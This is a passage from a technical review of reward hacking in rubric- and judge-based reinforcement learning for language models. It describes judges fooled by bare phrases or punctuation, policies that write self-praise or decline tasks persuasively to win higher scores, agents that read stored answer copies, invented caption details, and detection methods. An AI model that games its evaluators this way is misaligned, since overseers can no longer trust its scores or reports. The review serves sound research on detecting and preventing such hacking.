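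This also affects how to interpret the fall in factual correctness. The panel's instructions tied that rating to the number of false claims, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same error rate. They also required an answer that listed many items with several mistakes to score below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it somewhat favors the starting model's shorter answers. Each configuration had only one training run, and nobody has changed the balance of criteria to see whether the problem goes away.

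The effect was milder on HealthBench prompts. The same policy's answers became 1.7 times as long, and its overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Without a rubric, the panel preferred the starting model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence. But the policy wasn't trained on those criteria, and the ratings without a rubric didn't use them, so the type of question may better explain the smaller decline in quality.

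This policy's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points over the same training run. A model can therefore gain a lot on HealthBench while strong judges, asked without a rubric, like its answers slightly less. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported need the same caution.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to make the rubric less predictable. Each training step drops a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the score, but always keeps at least three. All 16 outputs for the prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, because the judge marks every criterion anyway.

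Suppose two answers each score 10 points above their group's average, one because it meets a single criterion worth 10 points and the other because it meets ten criteria worth 1 point each. If half the criteria are dropped at random at each step, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is 10 on some steps and 0 on others, a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.6. The reward is therefore much noisier for a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion than for an answer that is better in many ways.

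The researchers trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score. The test prompts came from other datasets, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Field | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropped | Late average, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
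| 8B | Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually changed the peak score by less than a point and never by more than 3.3. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The decline was still steep in science, where the 8B policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 with none dropped. An ordinary run stopped at its peak would have scored higher than any of these late averages, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is.

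Some rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, and it raised the gold score further in both fields at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated a group's outputs lowered it. In the medical 8B test, the late average was 27.0, below the run with no dropout.

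The reason dropout helps is less certain. Yang and colleagues treat the argument about noise as an intuition. Training averages out a lot of noise, so a trick that raises the score half the time should still spread. Dropout also can't do much about a judge's general preferences. In the CHERRL experiments of Wang and colleagues, policies learned to praise their own answers. If a judge marks criteria more generously when an answer contains such praise, it will do so whichever criteria remain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used rubrics, so these tests don't show whether a judge without one would prefer the answers.

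### Revising the list and adding penalties

Another approach is to revise the criteria as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of responses during training and turns the differences into new criteria. These can catch mistakes that became common only after the original rubric was written. The method improved results on AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

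*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of them, while keeping the original requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, so developers could combine it with methods that act during training. All these methods rely on a model to identify what is wrong with a response. If that model is biased toward long answers, it may not write a criterion that penalizes them.

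When a rubric mostly rewards responses for what they contain, the most direct fix seems to be adding negative criteria, which subtract points for faults. Yang and colleagues describe a method called RIFL that adds the same penalties for known failures to every rubric. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, its developers had seen policies write long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge.

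There is little evidence that such penalties help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The test may also have missed some of the benefit, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards what a response includes. Mahmoud and colleagues list targeted negative criteria as a next step but haven't tested them.

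### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Even a balanced rubric can fail by giving the best answers the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that scoring errors among high-scoring outputs cause most of the harm in training. Their theory starts from the earlier formula for the result of training with a KL penalty, in which each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(score/β).

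They measure an output's true quality by the share of the starting policy's outputs that it beats, so quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They assume that scores are spread evenly too, even if the evaluator puts outputs in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of outputs with score u, the trained policy's average quality is

∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, outputs that score in the top tenth make up 63% of what the trained policy writes, while those in the bottom half make up less than 1%. The formula then gives very different results for two evaluators that make equally many mistakes.

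| Evaluator | Average quality at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the bottom half | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the top half | 0.60 |

The KL divergence is the same in all three cases, about 1.3 nats. With a weaker penalty, the policy trained on the reversed top half gets even worse, because it concentrates on outputs that the evaluator wrongly scores highest.

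The theory assumes that outputs of equal quality get equal scores, which rules out the biases discussed earlier, such as a bonus for a friendly closing line. But high scores matter most for those biases too, because training makes the outputs that the evaluator scores highest more common.

The starting policy rarely produces excellent outputs, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. It then compared the two highest-scoring examples and added or refined criteria to capture the differences between them. In one medical case, two strong answers had the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

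Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the results against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
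| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four pairs from more varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

Overoptimisation also began later with more refined rubrics. In long runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics reached their highest win rates early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their win rates until late in training.

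The gains are consistent, though GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The refined rubrics were still unreliable on pairs of strong responses, where they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% with the initial rubrics (ties counted as errors). Rubrics refined on four less varied pairs agreed slightly more often, at 49.2%, but produced slightly worse policies, so accuracy on strong responses can't fully explain the gains.

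The refinements may also worsen the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In the health rubrics, the most common change (16.7%) required the answer to state or justify something explicitly, while new penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. If more criteria reward statements, training encourages longer answers. Zhang and colleagues did not report how judges without a rubric would rate the answers for accuracy and length.

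## Tying the reward to something that can be checked

Judges share biases, and a rubric rewards whatever it lists. Another option is to base part of the reward on something that can be checked. Nobody can check an essay as a whole, but it is possible to check whether it matches a good existing answer, gives a reader information they can use, or makes claims that an encyclopaedia confirms. These checks depend less on the evaluator's taste, but each misses some aspects of quality.

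### Judging against a reference answer

The smallest change is to show the judge a correct answer. The judge reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's output, and gives a reward of 1 if the output matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. This helps when a correct answer can take forms that a simple program wouldn't recognise, such as different explanations of the same chemical reaction. In Yue and Vance's abstention study, policies rewarded by a judge that saw the correct answer did slightly better than policies rewarded using the answer key.

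Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run of this kind that collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only a short phrase introducing a solution, and the judge kept accepting these phrases as correct.

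The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, some just single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often six of the judges accepted these responses on a set covering many subjects.

| Judge | Average acceptance, ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
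| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The large Qwen judge did much worse than the small one, and Zhao and colleagues report that larger judges were often more vulnerable. Having the judge reason first or take a majority vote didn't reliably help, but removing the question from its instructions helped a lot. Perhaps a capable judge given the question solves it, matches its own answer to the reference, and outputs "yes".

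Even a judge that rarely accepts an empty phrase can be a problem. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its problems. If the judge accepts the phrase half the time, the phrase gets an average reward of 0.5 and honest work gets 0.4, so training favours the phrase. If the judge accepts the phrase 1% of the time, honest work gets a higher average reward overall. But on problems the policy never solves, only the phrase is ever rewarded, and one accepted phrase in a group of eight responses gets an advantage of +2.65. Whether the policy starts using the phrase on other problems then depends on how often honest work succeeds there.

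To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 existing examples of responses and verdicts. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. Then they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on both sets. The new judges rejected nearly all of the ten test responses, none of which appeared among the fragments. The smaller judge also agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

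The repair is incomplete. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the smaller repaired judge still accepted one of the phrases 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a judge trained only on the original examples. The larger repaired judge accepted a bare comma 5.1% of the time. Policies can also learn other tricks, like the stray brackets and invented tags in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment.

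A reference essay is only one of many good essays. If it supports road pricing because of air quality and the policy's essay supports it because of fairness, the judge has to decide whether the fairness argument is as good, which is again a matter of opinion.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Another use of a reference needs no judge. The policy writes some reasoning z for a prompt x, and the reward measures how much that reasoning raises the probability of the reference answer y*:

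reward = log π(y* | x, z) − log π(y* | x)

The score is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in the reference, each given the tokens before it. No judge gives a verdict, so an empty opening raises the score only if it makes the reference more probable.

But the calculation treats every token alike, including those that carry little meaning. For example, the reference for the earlier medical question might be a sentence of ten tokens, nine of them ordinary wording and one the dose.

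| Reasoning | Probability of the correct dose | Probability of each other token | Log probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right dose | 0.90 | 0.5 | −6.3 |
| Finds the wrong dose | 0.05 | 0.8 | −5.0 |

The second piece of reasoning gets the higher reward because it predicts the phrasing better, even though a patient treated on its advice would get the wrong dose. Developers can reduce this problem by using short references that contain little except the answer. A reference essay, however, consists mostly of wording that its author could have chosen differently.

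This reward also lacks much of what makes reinforcement learning attractive for essays. The policy can produce any reasoning, but the target is still the annotator's essay, as in supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning that leads to a better essay gets no extra reward, and it may get less if it makes the annotator's essay less likely.

### Scoring a caption by what a reader can learn from it

A caption's purpose is to tell somebody what is in a picture, so one can test whether it does. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, had a policy write a caption and gave it to a language model that couldn't see the image. That model, the reader, then answered multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward was the share of answers that were right:

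reward = correct answers / questions asked

A large vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the questions. A smaller one filtered them, keeping only those it answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removed questions answerable from general knowledge, such as the colour of a banana. The researchers shuffled the answer options each time because the reader tended to pick options in certain positions.

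Suppose the photograph shows a woman in a green coat at a fruit stall. A sign offers three lemons for £2, a dog lies under the table, a clock shows ten past nine, and a bicycle leans against the wall. Each of these five details has one question with four options. When the caption doesn't mention a detail, assume the reader guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

| Caption | Expected correct answers | Reward |
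|---|---|---|
| Mentions only the woman's green coat | 1 + 4 × 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Describes everything except the bicycle | 4 + 0.25 | 0.85 |
| The same, plus a child with a balloon who isn't in the picture | 4 + 0.25 | 0.85 |
| The same as the second, but with a ladder against the wall | 4 + 0 | 0.80 |

The reward strongly favours detail. It penalises the ladder slightly, because one question happens to be about the wall, but it does not penalise the invented child. The reward also doesn't measure how well the caption reads, so a list of facts in random order would score as well as a clear description.

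In this example, the reward also favours stating any detail that is more than 25% likely to be true. Suppose the policy is 40% likely to be right about a detail. If a question covers it, stating it earns 0.4 of a mark on average and leaving it out earns 0.25, so the reward favours stating it even though it is probably wrong. If no question covers it, the choice doesn't affect the reward. Letting the reader reply "the caption doesn't say" for half a mark would raise the threshold from 25% to 50%, as the half mark for "I don't know" did in Yue and Vance's experiment.

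### What the caption reward achieved

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on about 75,000 images. They compared the result with two policies trained on scores from vision-model judges. In the main test, called Prism, a text-only model answers benchmark questions from captions.

| Caption model | Average Prism score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 |
| Trained with the UnifiedReward judge | 38.4 |
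| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Trained with the question-based reward | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 |

The two judges had opposite biases about length. UnifiedReward gave higher scores to short captions, probably because it was trained on brief ones, and the policy trained against it ended up producing a single word. The other judge gave higher scores to long captions, and its policy wrote long passages that had little to do with the image.

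Prism works almost exactly like the reward, so a policy trained on that reward was bound to do well on it. A better test is whether the captions are useful for something else. Xing and colleagues trained new vision models on captions and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With one set of training images, the new captions gave an average score of 59.9, compared with 57.1 for the original captions. With a second set, the averages were 58.7 and 56.7. These benchmarks also consist largely of questions about images, but here the models see the images themselves, so they must have learned something from the captions.

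Training didn't need many questions per image. Using one question for each of 20,000 images raised the average on five Prism benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three per image raised it to 48.5. This makes sense because the policy isn't given the question in advance, so even a single question encourages it to describe everything that a question might cover.

The obvious way to exploit this reward is to write longer captions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video, and captions kept growing until over 30% of them hit the length limit. Adding a reward term that gives full marks up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to zero at 3,072 kept the length stable without much change in the benchmark scores. But 2,048 tokens is already a very long caption, and the term doesn't penalize extra detail up to that point.

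The policy also learned the skills that the new questions covered. Some of the questions were about when events happened, and the policy's score on a test of locating events in time rose from 10.4 to 21.4.

### False details that no question covers

*VCap* (2026) points out that an invented detail carries no penalty if no question covers it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, observed this in a training run where the reward kept rising but the share of true statements in the captions fell markedly late in training. They also tested the finished CapRL model by splitting its captions into short claims and having a vision model check each one. CapRL scored 66.9, slightly below the 67.8 of the model it started from.

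The evidence on images is mixed, though. On a different test, Yang, Xing and colleagues found that training raised image captions' average score for covering the image's details from 59.3 to 73.7, but raised their average factuality score only from 79.3 to 80.5.

The drawback is clearer for video. In the next table, recall is the share of details in a reference description that the caption includes, and precision is the share of the caption's details that the reference supports.

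| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

On CaReBench objects, the share of unsupported details rose from about 20% to 29%. Yang, Xing and colleagues attribute some of this to true details that the references leave out and some to small errors and occasional inventions, but they don't separate the two. The trade may be worth it for somebody searching a video archive who wants every detail, but a blind person relying on the caption can't tell which details are wrong.

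### Checking one doubtful claim

One can also start from what the output says, rather than from the image, and check it. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, since an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate factual claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks only the claim most likely to be false. A second model, the critic, reads the biography and picks a claim, and an outside validator checks it, here by comparing it with Wikipedia.

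| Validator's finding | Reward for the policy | Reward for the critic |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | 0 | 1 |
| The claim is true | 1 | 0 |

Before looking anything up, the validator confirms that the claim appears in the biography. Otherwise the critic could win every time by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the policy.

Both models learn from these results through Direct Preference Optimization. The model that writes the biographies trains with those that passed the check as preferred examples and those that failed as rejected ones. The critic trains the same way on its successful and unsuccessful choices.

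The game is based on the idea that an output meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. So a perfect critic would need only one check per biography. If three of a biography's 30 claims are false, a critic that picks a claim at random finds a false one 10% of the time, so the policy's average reward is 0.9. A perfect critic finds a false claim every time, so the reward is 0.

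A perfect critic wouldn't be ideal at the start, however. The untrained 8-billion-parameter policy made about 12 false claims per biography, so nearly every biography would fail and training would have almost no preferred examples. A biography with 11 of its 12 errors corrected would still fail. A weaker critic gives partial credit, because a biography with fewer errors passes more often. Training the critic alongside the policy may therefore have the side benefit of making the test harder as the policy improves, although accuracy dipped slightly at first while the critic was still learning.

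Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. They compared the method with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with training on scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The figures are for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
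| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC produced slightly more accurate biographies than exhaustive checking did, with less than a fifth of the checks, but they contained slightly fewer true claims. The same fact-checking system supplied both the training signal and the final score. If that system wrongly rejects claims that Wikipedia omits, for example, a policy could learn to avoid such claims and look more accurate than it is.

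The validator matters more than the critic. Replacing the validator's findings with random ones lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 60.7% with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Freezing the critic had a less obvious effect.

| Critic | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy, no critic | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

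The frozen critic did slightly better on the main measure, but partly because its policy's answers contained less. They also had fewer true claims than before training. Wu and colleagues reasonably prefer the result with the trained critic.

The reward favours making fewer claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, a biography with 30 claims is entirely correct 4% of the time, and one with 15 claims is entirely correct 21% of the time. The instruction to write exactly eight sentences limits this effect, but the policy can still fill those sentences with vague statements. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the biography mentions what the person is known for.

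The method also worked for code, where the critic proposes an input that might make a program fail. Training with the critic on 2,000 problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. Training with a full set of tests for each program raised it to 52.3, using about 22,000 problems and 40 times as many test runs. Training with a reward model lowered the average from 50.8 to 49.1. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the share of its proposals that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, because the policy had learned what the critic tended to propose.

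RLAC's critic learns from outside information throughout training, because the validator checks whether each of the critic's choices was right. The self-updating reward model in *The Flip Side of RLHF* has no such outside check.

An essay has fewer claims that a validator can check. It could find "traffic fell by a fifth in the first year" to be false, but "road pricing can transform a city" is too vague to test. If only testable claims can lose points, training can push the policy to write more vague ones, which makes the essay worse in a way that the check can't detect.

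### Combining checks with opinions

Since each check misses something, developers can add several rewards together. Tang and colleagues kept the question-based reward for captions and added a correctness reward. For the correctness reward, they split the caption into short claims, and a vision model looked at the image and scored how well it supported each claim. The total was

0.05 × share of questions answered + 0.95 × average correctness

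In GRPO, the influence of each part of the reward depends on its weight and on how much it varies between captions for the same image, so weights this unequal can still give the parts comparable influence. Suppose the share of questions answered has a standard deviation of 0.2 between captions, and correctness, which is high for nearly every caption, has a standard deviation of 0.02. With equal weights, the share answered would have ten times as much influence on the advantages as correctness, but with these weights, correctness has about twice as much as the share answered.

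The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model and tested each reward separately on captions of charts and of images containing text. Higher is better in every column.

| Reward | Charts, questions answered | Charts, correctness | Text, questions answered | Text, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Questions only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
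| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Training with the correctness reward alone made captions of images with text slightly more accurate but much less informative. The combination did better than the untrained model on all four measures.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports the same problem with judges that score a whole caption. Training against them quickly reduced false statements, but the captions left out many more facts. Rewards based on differences between individual claims gave developers more control over this trade-off. One version kept omissions low, and another steadily reduced false statements without adding many omissions.

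The correctness reward still depends on a model's judgments, even if each one is small. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the policy started from the same model that checked the claims. If the policy mistakes a grey cat for a rabbit, the checker may well make the same mistake.

How developers combine the fact check and the judge's score also matters. Suppose an essay gets 0.3 for passing the fact check and up to 0.7 from the judge. An essay that fails but gets full marks from the judge earns 0.70, more than the 0.65 earned by one that passes and gets half marks, so the policy can make up for false claims by raising its judge score. Developers can prevent this by giving no reward to essays that fail, but the judge then becomes more important once the policy passes reliably. If all eight essays in a group pass, their rewards differ only by the judge's scores, and GRPO amplifies those differences,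 including any caused by the judge's biases.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for giving mechanical checks this kind of veto. In his system, a judge can reject a change that passed the mechanical checks but can't approve one that failed them. His evidence comes from several months of running systems, mostly for contract review, that automatically rewrite prompts to improve a score. These systems don't train a policy by reinforcement learning, but they put similar pressure on the score.

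### Whether a checkable substitute is any better

All these designs arguably replace one proxy with another. Answering questions about a photograph isn't the same as describing it well, and a biography without errors may still be dull or misleading. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to any score that isn't equivalent to true quality, whether it comes from a judge or a program.

Some of Wahi's own cases support this objection, because the mechanical part failed. In one, a system was trying to make a judge's ratings of code agree with those of experts. It replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the software silently gave everything a 3 out of 5. Since 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's real ratings had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder. In another,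 an incorrect label in the answer key led the system to delete correct rules. Agents also found stored copies of the answers and scored 100%, when their true success rate was 68%.

The usual reply is that errors in a check are easier to find and fix than errors in an opinion, and these cases support that. Anyone who opened the winning prompt could see that the rubric was gone, and correcting the label or hiding the stored answers fixes that problem for good. But the Meta and Yale researchers knew exactly how their policy was fooling the gold judge and couldn't stop it by rewriting the judge's instructions.

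The reply is less convincing for things that a check leaves out, because someone has to suspect an omission before they can measure it. When a caption mentions a child who isn't in the image, the reward's questions are still fair and the answers are still right. A Prism score, which works like the reward, would look fine too. Tang and colleagues noticed the problem by starting from the caption's claims and comparing them with the image, whereas the reward started from the image.

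Wahi describes catching some of these cases by planting test cases that no honest system can pass, so that success is evidence of cheating. For captions, the equivalent would be a question about something that isn't in the picture, such as the colour of a hat when nobody is wearing one. If the reader can find the answer in the caption, the policy has invented that detail.

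## Telling better answers from better scores

The training reward rises both when a policy improves and when it learns to exploit its evaluator. To tell these apart, developers need a measurement that training hasn't targeted, usually the scores of a second evaluator.

### Choosing a second evaluator

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object. Both score the quality of generated text, but developers use reward models to train a model and metrics to monitor it. Both can give text a high score for an incidental feature, such as a confident tone, rather than for its quality. Yet researchers in the two fields rarely build on each other's work, and citations between the fields make up fewer than 10% of the total.

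Under GRPO, the reward has to correctly rank several answers to one prompt, while a second evaluator used for monitoring has to correctly rank checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) using averages over hundreds of prompts. A noisy evaluator can therefore still be good at monitoring, as long as it has no consistent bias.

To reduce the risk of a shared bias, the second evaluator should come from a different model family and should not have learned from the preference labels behind the reward. If those labels favoured a keyword, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, both evaluators could learn to reward it and would score the policy as improved. Giving the same judge new instructions isn't enough. Gehrmann cites studies in which more detailed instructions barely changed a judge's performance, which suggests that judges rely mainly on criteria they have already learned.

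The second evaluator should also score the answers without the rubric, because an evaluator that follows the rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the panel's majority verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on only 27.8% of prompts.

Even judges from different companies can make many of the same errors. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised, using 7,793 examples that people had already judged. Each model matched the human verdict on 70 to 74% of them. If two such models made independent errors, they would agree about 60% of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time. Human raters agreed only 73% of the time, so some of the models' shared "errors" are probably mistakes in the human labels, but those mistakes seem unlikely to account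 for the whole difference between 60% and 89%.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three models, each from a different company, shows a similar pattern. Each model agreed with the other two on 95 to 97% of verdicts, but scored only 79 to 81 against medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The comparison is rough because the measures and the answers differed, and experts may agree with each other no better than the models agreed with them. Still, it suggests that the panel's close agreement is weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

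A policy can fool a second evaluator with the same trick that fooled the first. One policy did this by learning to decline tasks persuasively. Public benchmarks may not expose the problem, because many also use a language model as the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that such judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

A narrow metric may be more independent than another general-purpose judge. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations that are hard to rank. It beat GPT-4o on translations from English into Chinese (86% against 80%) and into German (68% against 61%), but did much worse on translations into English. For the summaries, a model trained for that task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, while no general language model exceeded 0.50. Each such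 metric covers only one aspect of quality, so developers would need several.

The second evaluator becomes less independent the more a developer uses it to make decisions. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints, and the second evaluator's average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 1.9 points above the true average. Scoring it again on new prompts corrects for this luck, but not for any evaluator bias that helped it get chosen. Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but keep training rewards separate from evaluation metrics.

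### The self-internalisation gap

Running three large judges on every criterion at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that needs no judge and compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric C in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each answer y with the rubric and without it:

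gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)] / (number of tokens in y)

On average, the gap is zero or negative. At a gap of −0.3, a typical token of a rubric-guided answer is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it, and at −0.1 it is about 90% as probable. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric and trying to meet it.

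In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 over the course of training. Any two quantities that rise through most of a run will be strongly correlated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the training reward peaked at or just before the final checkpoint. The gap kept closing until the end of training with the stronger judge, but with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, it levelled off or widened partway through.

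The gap can therefore help decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on policies of three sizes, trained on medical prompts with the weaker judge. Stopping by this signal gave the checkpoint with the highest panel reward for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one 75 steps before the peak for the 32-billion-parameter policy. These checkpoints lost at most 0.13% of the panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The signal was accurate, but stopping too late also lowered the panel's rubric scores only slightly.

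The gap could also close because the rubric-guided answers got worse. To check this, the researchers had the panel score those answers throughout both runs that used the weaker judge. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. With the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.75 and 0.65, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without it. Training seems to have partly taught the model to produce, without the rubric, the kind of answers it could already produce with it.

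Longer answers don't explain the results. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weaker judge and 2.8 times as long with the stronger one, yet the gap stalled only with the weaker judge.

The gap's main weakness is that it is measured against answers written to satisfy the rubric, as if those were ideal. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel, judging without the rubric, came to prefer the starting model. If a rubric mostly rewards adding detail, a policy that adds more detail unprompted will have a smaller gap, whether or not the detail is useful or true. The gap can therefore suggest when a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good.

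### Changing the form or the content

An experimenter can also edit outputs and see how their scores change. The Evaluator Stress Test, introduced in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), changes an output's form while keeping its content fixed. If the score changes a lot, it depends on something other than content.

Suppose the starting policy's essays average 7.0 and the trained policy's average 8.4. An editor removes headings and friendly closing lines from both sets without changing the arguments, and the averages fall to 6.9 and 7.2. The trained policy's lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3, so most of the apparent improvement came from the headings and closing lines. Whether that counts as hacking depends on whether readers also find the headings useful.

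On language-model tasks, the test had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, so about a quarter of its alarms were false and it missed about a fifth of the cases of actual hacking. Precision depends on how common hacking is. If half the test cases involved hacking, these figures imply that the test raises an alarm on about 27% of honest outputs. At that rate, if only one output in ten involved hacking, its precision would fall to about 24%, and about three in four alarms would be false. Wang and colleagues note that the method targets DPO and systems other than language models, so its accuracy on rubric-based reinforcement learning is uncertain.

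The test also can't catch hacks in an answer's content. If a policy has learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence, that evidence remains after an editor changes the layout. *RubricRobustness* instead damages answers that a rubric-based grader has already scored, then checks whether the score changes. It reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of the answer or adds irrelevant text. A grader that gives the same score after a statement has been reversed can't be relied on to penalise false statements.

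### Searching the training log

Hacking often leaves a trace in the training log, because a habit that was rare early on becomes common among high-scoring outputs. Wang and colleagues built an agent to look for such traces and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned a planted bias. The agent could read the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores at each step, but the researchers didn't tell it which bias they had planted or how much of the score came from it.

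The agent compares outputs from early and late in training and forms a hypothesis about which feature changed. It measures how common that feature is at several training steps, then checks more steps near where its frequency rises. The table compares the agent's estimates of when hacking began with the range the researchers had calculated, and includes the agent's description of the hacking behavior.

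| Planted bias | Reference range (steps) | Agent's estimate | Agent's description |
|---|---|---|---|
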